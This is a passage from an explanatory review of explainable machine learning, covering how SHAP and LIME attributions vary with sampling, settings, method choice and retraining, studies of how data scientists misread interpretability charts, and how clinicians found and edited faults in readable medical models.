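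## Would another method or a retrained model give the same explanation?

A bank that explains the same refusal twice may get two different charts. The difference may come from new random samples, a changed setting such as the baseline, a different explanation method, or a retrained model. Someone who sees only the two charts can't tell which of these is the cause, and each calls for a different response.

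| What changed | What stayed the same | What a different chart means |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Model, method and settings | The attributions are rough estimates, and more samples will help |
| Settings | Model and method | The two charts may answer different questions |
| Method | Model | The methods may measure different things, or one may be inaccurate |
| Model, through retraining | Method and settings | The new model may rely on different features |

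### Random samples and settings

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured how random sampling affects explanations of a neural network that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They explained the same network 20 times with KernelSHAP, each time drawing 50 new comparison cases and ranking the measurements by the average size of their attributions. They called a pair of measurements unstable if the two changed places in the ranking more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 11% were unstable with 50 comparison cases and 4% with 200. Retraining had a much larger effect, with 87% of the pairs unstable across 20 retrained networks.

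Taking more samples doesn't remove differences caused by settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines a setting users seldom think about, whether a number such as age is represented as an exact value or a range. Switching to ranges left the predictions almost unchanged but shifted the SHAP attributions by more than KernelSHAP's sampling noise. LIME's attributions also shifted, but usually by no more than they vary between runs.

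Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well LIME's simple model fits the black box. In this experiment, the typical fit score stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every condition, even when the attribution for age clearly changed, so users could have learned almost nothing about the change from the score. The paper recommends reporting a "noise floor", the amount by which attributions vary when only the random seed changes. Smaller differences need no further explanation.

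The baseline can have a larger effect. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from all zeros to the average case reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same case. They consider this a fault only if a researcher hides the choice of baseline or presents the result as the only correct explanation.

### Disagreement between methods

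Krishna, Han and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), for which they interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that attribution sizes could not be compared across methods, and looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign.

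Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose that LIME ranks late payments first, debt second and income third, and gives only income a negative sign. SHAP ranks late payments first, income second and debt third, all with positive signs. The two explanations would then score as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features that appear in both top threes | 3/3 |
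| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |

They then used four datasets to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that rely on a neural network's gradient. They took enough samples to make sampling noise negligible. For a network that predicted the COMPAS risk rating of criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.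 On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the higher scores are less reassuring than they look. The COMPAS data has only seven features, and feature agreement was measured as the overlap between two top-five lists. Two lists of five drawn at random would share about 3.6 features on average, for a score of 0.71.

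The pattern of disagreement also suggests that many of the methods measured different things. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures the model's slope, while the second also accounts for how far the case is from a reference point. For the one-feature model x(10 − x) at x = 7, SHAP gives +6 and the gradient is −4, and both are correct.

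Sarpong and Commey therefore propose treating a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after checks for simpler causes. The user first confirms that both methods use the same features and explain the same output, since one might explain a probability and the other log-odds. The user then compares the baselines and how each method treats absent features, and finally reruns each method with more samples.

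In 2022, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method was inherently better, for instance because it had sounder theory or a more recent paper. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky for anyone reviewing a model, because the explanation that looks wrong may be the one that reveals a fault. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

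One early response, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), made agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective, so that a developer could choose how much disagreement to accept. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone is weak evidence that their explanations are faithful to the model.

Later work has looked at explanations that differ even when the method is the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout and compares different types of model that make the same predictions. Their attributions can still differ, much as the bank's EBM and its black box differed on whether an income of $45,000 counted for or against the applicant.

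### Why retraining can reorder the features

Even two models of the same type, trained on the same data, can rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can avoid this problem entirely when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Take a bank whose model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which tend to move together. The theorem concerns three properties that one might want from a ranking of their importance:

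- **Faithful:** if a model's attributions are larger for income than for the debt ratio, the ranking puts income higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced.
- **Complete:** the ranking always puts one of two features above the other, so it allows no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions.)

The proof assumes that training can produce a model A that relies more on income and a model B that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If income is first for model A, stability requires it to be first for model B too, but faithfulness to model B requires the debt ratio to be first. Putting the debt ratio first leads to the same contradiction with model A. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

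The theorem's practical importance depends on how often models like A and B both exist. They always do if two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, because swapping the roles of the two features in any model that relies more on income gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking.

Boosted trees tend to produce such imbalances. Whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to use captures most of the information they share, leaving less for the other. Under simplified assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the first feature appears in 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as many for ρ = 0.9. In their experiments the ratio at that correlation was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth, but even a small imbalance determines which feature ranks first. An EBM should be less prone to this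 because it gives every feature an equal turn and averages over random subsets of the data.

Two correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also about equally important. In the tumour data, the perimeter and area of the largest cells have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and boosted-tree models reversed their order about 48% of the time. Two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance changed places only 2% of the time. Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features in data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and no instability in any of them.

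To estimate how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They then looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

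The 68% is a share of datasets, not of explanations. A dataset counts if it has a single unstable pair of features, even if neither feature matters much, and larger datasets have many more pairs. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of reversal is just 10%. But stable pairs can also be counted as unstable. By their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold by chance 7.5% of the time, and this can happen many times in a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs.

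### A different reason for the same refusal

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If the lender takes those reasons from a SHAP ranking, retraining the model can change them. For example, the lender might cite insufficient income using one version of the model, but too much debt relative to income using another version trained on the same records with a different random seed.

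Caraker and colleagues say the two reasons in this example can swap roughly half the time. That is the theoretical maximum, reached when the features are equally important. In their own test on 10,000 artificial credit records, income and the debt ratio swapped only 8% of the time, even though their correlation was 0.99.

The reasons for individual refusals were less stable in a second simulation, where salary, bonus, overtime, commission and company shares were correlated. The researchers trained 25 models and compared the top reason for refusing the same applicants under each one. The top reason differed between models for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would make little difference to most applicants. A swap between income and debt matters more, because it could lead one person to look for better-paid work and another in the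 same position to pay off a loan.

A lender that keeps one model and calculates its attributions exactly will give the same reason for the same decision every time. The reason may change when the lender retrains the model or an auditor trains a separate copy. Caraker and colleagues warn that two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected characteristic. Auditors can avoid that conflict by examining the model in use, but their finding may no longer hold after the next update.

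### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues respond by giving up completeness and allowing ties. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results across models. If income and the debt ratio are interchangeable, each ranks higher in about half the models, so their averages converge. The bank still makes its decisions with its original model.

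With a limited number of models, the two averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. For M models, the researchers compute

Z = |d| / (s/√M),

where d is the average difference between the two features' importance and s is the standard deviation of that difference across models. They treat the order as unreliable if Z is below 1.96. Suppose that 25 models give an average difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Then Z is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, and the bank should report a tie.

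If the true difference is 0.05, using more models will eventually reveal it. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 2.71·s²/d² models, which here is 44. In experiments on artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data for a single model didn't reduce them.

Features of similar importance take more models to rank consistently. Averages of 25 models still reversed the order of the perimeter and area of the largest tumour cells 30% of the time. The researchers report no reversals with 50 models, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so this is weak evidence of what a fresh set of 50 would show. Their formula gives an estimate of about 120 models for this pair.

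Averaging requires more training, and it also changes what the explanation describes. Suppose that income has an importance of 0.8 and the debt ratio 0.2 in half the models, and the reverse is true in the other half. The average is 0.5 for each, which isn't true of any model. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal letter could name income and the debt ratio as joint reasons. That wording would still hold after retraining, but if the bank's own model relied almost entirely on income, the letter would partly describe models that never assessed the applicant. For questions about one model, they recommend showing its SHAP values, with a warning about instability, next to the average.

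### Reliability scores and reporting checklists

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Reliability Index to measure stability on a single scale. The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance an explanation moves after a small change. It is 1 if the explanation doesn't move and falls to 0.5 when Δ is 1. Separate versions cover noise in the inputs, redundant features, retraining and gradual shifts in the data, and another compares successive moments in a time series.

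In tests on brain recordings, motion sensors and electricity demand, SHAP scored between 0.51 and 0.57 for noise in the inputs. These figures call for some caution because the same table lists a negative distance for SHAP under retraining, which is impossible by definition.

A high score also doesn't make an explanation useful. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes, whatever the case or the model, scores a perfect 1. In one test, a simple model trained on the features that such an explanation ranked highest had no predictive value. Features chosen by a gradient method accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome, although that method scored only 0.21 for stability over time. If a retrained model really has shifted from income to the debt ratio, a faithful explanation has to change, which lowers its retraining score.

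Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to disclose how they produced an explanation. Three of the ten items on their checklist define the question: the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it treats absent features, how it chooses samples, which axioms it satisfies, and how much random error remains. The last three cover evidence. Researchers should report a basic check, such as confirming that the explanation changes when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. They should also give at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and list the known weaknesses that apply. Disclosure can't guarantee honesty, however, and Sarpong and Commey note that a model's owner can make the explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless.

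None of the ten items requires retraining the model. Caraker and colleagues offer a standard disclosure that would fill this gap. It includes a list of the correlated features, an estimate of how often their order changes under retraining, and a recommendation that readers treat them as interchangeable. They also suggest reporting the group's combined importance, which is more stable than each member's. The bank could then state how much income and the debt ratio count together, and add that their order depends partly on chance.

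## Do data scientists read the charts correctly?

A data scientist usually trains the model, picks the explanation method and its settings, and decides which charts to pass on to reviewers such as loan officers. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people who worked with machine learning at 20 companies and described this division of labour. "Model builders", mostly data scientists, examined their models, in many cases with LIME or SHAP. They commonly shared feature rankings with colleagues, including "model breakers" such as doctors and business analysts, who knew the field and could spot problems. The builders often struggled to judge what these colleagues didn't know. If a builder misreads a chart, a domain expert may receive the wrong chart, or the right one with a mistaken interpretation.

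### Eleven data scientists and six problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how data scientists use InterpretML and SHAP. Three of the researchers, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, had also developed InterpretML. The team first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six of these problems into a task that used 1994 US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000.

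Eleven data scientists at a large technology company took part. Six used an EBM, whose curves a reader can inspect directly, and five used SHAP charts of a LightGBM model. Each had a printed tutorial and a notebook containing the data, the model and the charts. They explored these freely and then answered ten questions, six of them about the problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by (of 11) |
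|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed as different employers | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly working hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 |
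| Too few cases to learn from | A request to improve the model after seeing explanations of 20 errors | 8 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. The scoring was lenient: any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing, counted as noticing. The two problems that most people noticed also depended least on reading a chart. The other four were faults in the data itself, and the 11 participants together noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

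The fault in the age data made the model's predictions spike at 38. One participant observed that 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income, couldn't say why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another compared average ages in the data, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and said, "All's good!" But the comparison used the same faulty data as the model, so it was bound to agree. The participant took SHAP's correct description of the model as evidence that the model was right.

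Two others relied on the tools too little. One dismissed the EBM's charts as visualization without interpretation. The other stopped trusting SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values, and wanted to recheck every answer.

Baghele's (2021) master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, repeated the exercise with ten data scientists at a bank, using home-equity loan data. Nine of them noticed a spike that Baghele had created in the same way. They still found only about two of seven problems each, and noticing a problem didn't always lead them to act on it. One participant wondered aloud why the curve jumped, then gave the top rating of 7 both for understanding the explanation and for finding it reasonable. The group was still reluctant to deploy the model, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 7. Familiarity with credit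 data may have made them more cautious, but some also objected to the model's low accuracy.

### A survey with scrambled charts

The hands-on study had only eleven participants, too few to compare two tools, so Kaur and colleagues followed it with a survey of 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of 46 to 51. Two groups saw the EBM's charts and two saw SHAP's. For each tool, one group saw the real charts, and the other saw global and local explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important.

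The EBM groups did better than the SHAP groups on four multiple-choice questions about the charts, such as which feature ranked third. They were also more confident that they understood the charts and reported less mental effort. All three differences appeared with both the real and the scrambled charts.

These results favour the EBM, but the two tools explained different models. The researchers would have preferred to use SHAP on the EBM too, but it took too much computation. The EBM and the LightGBM model were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%, but one may have learned curves that are easier to read than the other's. The chart layouts also differed, and one participant in the hands-on study complained of needing calipers to compare the features in SHAP's chart of a single prediction. The survey therefore can't show whether the advantage came from the model, the explanation method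 or the way the charts were drawn. Bordt and von Luxburg later obtained almost identical numbers from KernelSHAP and an EBM's own curve, so an experiment could now keep the model and the numbers constant and vary only how the charts are drawn.

Scrambling the names made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, and those who saw scrambled EBM charts were more sceptical than those who saw scrambled SHAP charts. But the scrambling didn't measurably change how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Overall, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale, 14% were neutral and 18% rated it below.

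Willingness to deploy is an imperfect measure of how well people read the charts. The model was about 90% accurate on held-out data, and some participants said they based their rating on such figures or on past experience. The decision was also hypothetical, and a participant who would approve the model in a survey might ask for more tests at work.

The clearest evidence of misreading came when Kaur and colleagues asked the simpler question of what each chart's axes represented. One axis in every chart showed a score and was labeled only "Score" or "SHAP value".

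| Type of chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the title | No understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature's effect | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Some who wrote only "SHAP value" may have understood more than they wrote. But about half showed no understanding, and many of them thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual outcome. Someone who made this mistake with the loan applicant's chart could read the +0.9 beside debt as a 90% risk of default.

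People with more machine learning experience tended to read the charts more accurately and be less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with only two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, and another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts.

### Do ready-made charts discourage checking?

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, looked to bounded rationality to explain these results. This is the theory that people reason with limited time, information and attention. They often settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one, a habit psychologists call satisficing. The researchers predicted that ready-made charts would encourage this habit and that interactive tools would counteract it.

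The researchers registered their predictions in advance and divided 119 practitioners among five groups. Everyone worked with the census data, again with the false ages and the duplicate education feature. One group saw EBM charts and another saw SHAP charts. Two groups used interactive tools that let them edit cases and compare predictions. One had Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, which ran on the EBM, and the other had Google's What-If Tool, which used SHAP. The control group had a boosted-tree model with no ready-made charts, but they could write code to get explanations, with some examples and links to help.

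Each participant answered five questions about the data and the model, and could open one hint per question.

| Group | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| EBM charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

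The control group spent four to six times as long on the questions as the other groups and scored 15 to 18 percentage points higher. The other groups' scores look even worse compared with the 40% expected from random guessing, since the researchers counted two of each question's five options as correct.

The control group could use explanations too, so this doesn't mean that explanations themselves are harmful. That group mainly differed in having to find or compute its own. Writing code accounts for some of the extra time its members took, which also varied widely from person to person. They opened about twice as many hints on how to interpret a model's output as the groups with static charts did. But hints alone can't account for the result, since the groups with interactive tools opened just as many and scored no better than those with static charts.

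The evidence for satisficing is weaker than the evidence that the groups performed differently. To detect it, the researchers included tempting wrong answers. In one question, participants had to infer the model's hidden prediction from a chart of a person's attributions. The positive contributions outweighed the negative ones, so the correct answer was a high income. One wrong option was based on the large negative bar for the intercept, the model's starting score, and another on the fact that the person had never married.

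Kaur and colleagues report that the groups with tools mostly chose "plausible" answers, as their theory predicts. But three of the five options counted as plausible, including one of the correct ones, so random guessing would produce such answers 60% of the time, and these groups chose them 55% to 65% of the time. Combining the paper's counts with its accuracy scores shows that 38% to 46% of the tool groups' answers were plausible but wrong, compared with 35% in the control group and 40% for random guessing. These numbers could come from people who settled for a tempting answer or from people who hardly tried. Everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of performance.

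The interactive tools didn't have the predicted benefit. Participants found them harder to use, and one described the interface as "extremely burdensome". The researchers suggest that people stopped looking at the static charts because they seemed so easy, and gave up on the interactive tools because they were so tiring. They came up with the explanation for the interactive tools after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

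In this experiment, people who answered more accurately tended to be less confident in their answers and more suspicious of errors in the data. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who read the charts accurately were more confident that they understood them. The two findings may be compatible, because the survey asked what a chart displayed and the experiment asked about the data and model behind it. The control group alone could also explain the experiment's pattern, because its members were more accurate and less confident than the other participants.

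### Experts and novices

Inexperience may not be the main reason data scientists misread the charts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Participants thought aloud, then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, and both groups were highly confident, at about 6 out of 7.

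The researchers attribute the difference to working style more than ability. Novices spent longer on the tutorial, examined every chart closely and went back to the charts before answering. Experts began with their own hypotheses, looked carefully at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many then relied on their first impressions or wrote their own code. Several questions tested whether people could recognize a type of chart or interpret its colours, which favoured the novices' approach. A high score on such questions doesn't show that someone could judge whether the model was fit for use.

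With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance. It is about two thirds of one question, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The paper reports no significance test, but these figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour. The result is consistent with no difference or a moderate advantage for experts.

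The novice and expert groups also overlapped in their test scores. The researchers set a cut-off of 67% on a test of AI knowledge, then adjusted the groups after interviewing people about their experience. According to the paper's list of participants, seven of the 11 novices had scored above the cut-off, one of them at 94%, and one expert had scored only 45%. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30 years old, so the study offers little evidence about people with decades of practice.

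Recruiting real specialists was difficult. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of recruits, who came from Reddit and LinkedIn, after interviews showed that most knew far less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The 2024 experiment also recruited partly through Reddit and accepted anyone who rated their own experience at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7, so some of its participants may have had little practice.

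The comments people made while they worked are more informative than the scores. One expert couldn't tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, which it isn't. Several experts saw signs of faults in the data or the model but blamed SHAP, which gave them a reason to ignore the tool just when it was showing them something useful. Only two clearly distinguished the explanation from the model it described.

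Novices tended to make the opposite mistake and treat SHAP's output as the truth about the passengers. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, then judged that an individual prediction fitted this pattern. In fact women were far more likely to survive, and another novice read this from the charts.

### Why do specialists misread the charts?

Researchers have proposed several reasons besides satisficing, with uneven evidence. One is that people trust a tool because it is popular. In the 2020 hands-on study, a participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. This explanation remains a conjecture because it rests on a few people's remarks, and none of the studies showed the same charts under both a famous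 and an unfamiliar name. Baghele looked for the same reasoning among the bank's data scientists, but none of the ten based an answer on a tool's popularity.

There is more evidence that people invent stories to fit a chart. One survey participant approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit assets. The scrambled charts partly tested this tendency. If people could make sense only of real patterns, they should have rated explanations with false rankings as less reasonable, but the false rankings had no measurable effect on that rating. One participant who saw scrambled SHAP charts wrote that the features listed for a high earner made "actual sense". The survey didn't test whether such stories cause people to miss faults. To find out, researchers could ask half of the participants to write down what they expect a chart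 to show before they see it.

Unclear scales are another likely cause. The 2020 survey measured how often people misunderstood the score axis, and participants in all three hands-on studies had similar trouble. One of the bank's data scientists asked whether the scores had been normalized, and an expert in the *Titanic* study wanted to see the calculation behind them. None of these studies compared the usual axis titles with clearer ones, so whether better labels would prevent the mistakes is untested. In the 2020 studies, most people misread the values even though the tutorials explained them.

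## Can domain experts find a model's faults from its explanations?

Data scientists using InterpretML and SHAP missed most of the faults that researchers had planted in an income model. A doctor reviewing a medical model knows things those data scientists didn't, such as how hospital staff record a measurement and what happens to patients after a prediction. Medicine also provides the best-known case of people finding a dangerous pattern in a model because they could read it.

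### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers nevertheless considered the neural networks too risky to use on patients.

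The reason was a rule in another, less accurate model made up of readable if-then rules. The rule predicted that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they judged that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

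The rule predicted deaths accurately, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because a hospital would send asthma patients home and deny them the treatment that had kept their death rate low. Testing the model on held-out records couldn't reveal this danger, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same intensive care.

The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could remove this pattern, for example by dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they had no way to find out what similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women, like asthma patients, received especially aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them correct the weight by hand.

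Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with an additive model of the same type as InterpretML's EBM. The dataset had 46 features for 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model had one term per feature and ten interaction terms. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

This model had also learned the asthma pattern, but asthma had its own chart, which showed that it lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs, either setting the asthma term to zero or using medical expertise to redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the team instead deleted the asthma feature and retrained the model, a correlated feature such as wheezing could take over part of the asthma effect.

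The charts showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

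The asthma rule alone is limited evidence that doctors can find faults in a chart, because the rule would puzzle almost anyone and the researchers already knew to look for it by 2015. The doctors mainly helped by explaining it. The findings on chest pain and lung disease are better evidence that readable curves can reveal unsuspected problems, although Caruana and colleagues left both for further investigation.

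### Editing a model's curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool for making such repairs without writing code. It runs in a web browser, works with InterpretML's models and displays one shape function at a time. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring point or set it to zero. GAM Changer can also make the selected part only rise or only fall, while changing it as little as possible.

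Two physicians on the research team helped edit the pneumonia model and a second model, which predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second model was trained on the records of 26,564 children.

| Model and feature | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: asthma | Asthma lowers the risk | Set to zero | Asthma patients might miss necessary care |
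| Pneumonia: age | Risk plunges after 100 | Raised to the level of slightly younger patients | Very few patients are that old, and a low score could deny them care |
| Pneumonia: age | Risk jumps between 86 and 87 | Straight line from 81 to 87 | Patients just below the jump might miss care |
| Sepsis: temperature | Risk peaks near 96°F | Straight line across the peak | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F riskier than 95°F |
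| Sepsis: temperature | Risk dips at 103–104°F | Flattened | The dip may reflect delayed treatment |
| Sepsis: blood pressure | Risk falls at very low readings | Raised | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |

The physician working on the sepsis model also kept a plateau in the curve for breathing rate, across moderately raised rates, that a tidier edit would have removed. The plateau was probably informative, because many children in this range have bronchiolitis or asthma and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The physician smoothed out only the small dips.

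After each edit, GAM Changer's first panel shows the model's new accuracy on a whole sample of cases, on those in the edited range, or on a group such as women. A second panel shows how the affected people differ from the rest. A third logs the edits, which the user can explain or undo. The user must confirm every edit before saving the model. When the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. Both had survived, but the edited model predicted that they would die. The second panel showed that the edit disproportionately affected women, who live longer on average.

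These checks can reveal an edit that accidentally ruins the model, but they can't show that an edit is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that changing a small part of one curve barely affects overall accuracy. A correct repair can even lower measured accuracy. For example, removing the asthma effect makes the model worse at predicting the old records, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often.

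The formal evaluation involved seven data scientists and no physicians. All seven already built additive models at work, and the researchers recruited them through the issue board of a software library for such models. In sessions of about an hour, they edited a model of loan repayment. On average, they rated the tool 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. The suggested tasks named several curves to change, so the sessions were a poor test of whether participants could find faults themselves. At the time, the team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there, which is the kind of study needed to show whether the edits help patients.

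One of the suggested edits may have removed a true pattern. The loan model rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than applicants with slightly more, and the task was to raise the score of those with almost no debt. Five of the seven participants thought the original curve made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to account for experience, and the other because they didn't want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant wanted to consult finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend.

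Editing a model so that it doesn't penalise people without debt reflects a judgement about fairness rather than a factual correction. A bank could reasonably make that judgement, but it should record the edit as a fairness decision, since the edited model may underestimate the risk of lending to these applicants. A true but unfamiliar pattern can look as odd on a chart as a faulty one, so an expert who removes every surprising pattern will be left with a model that reflects only what they already believed.

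### A review in four rounds

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a clinical team repeatedly corrected the way a model was built. The model predicts which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury, to help doctors decide who needs a CT scan. A language model read the clinical notes and proposed yes-or-no questions about each child. A linear model then combined the answers to five questions. After each round, an emergency clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists reviewed the result.

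| Round | AUROC | What the team found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | "Brain bleed" had a large weight, although doctors usually learn of a bleed only from the scan | Removed children who already had scan results |
| 1 | 0.92 | The model used whether a note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness | Reworded the questions to describe the child, not the note |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score on that scale raised the predicted risk | Required each weight to have the expected sign |
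| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC was 0.93 at one hospital site and 0.71 at the other | Gave the two sites equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUROC was 0.93 and 0.80 at the two sites | Stopped |

The weight for "brain bleed" revealed leakage, meaning the model had information it wouldn't have when doctors needed the prediction. Many of the children had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis already in their notes. The clinician found the weight suspicious because they knew when doctors learn about a bleed. A data scientist who knew only that bleeding and brain injury go together might have found it reassuring.

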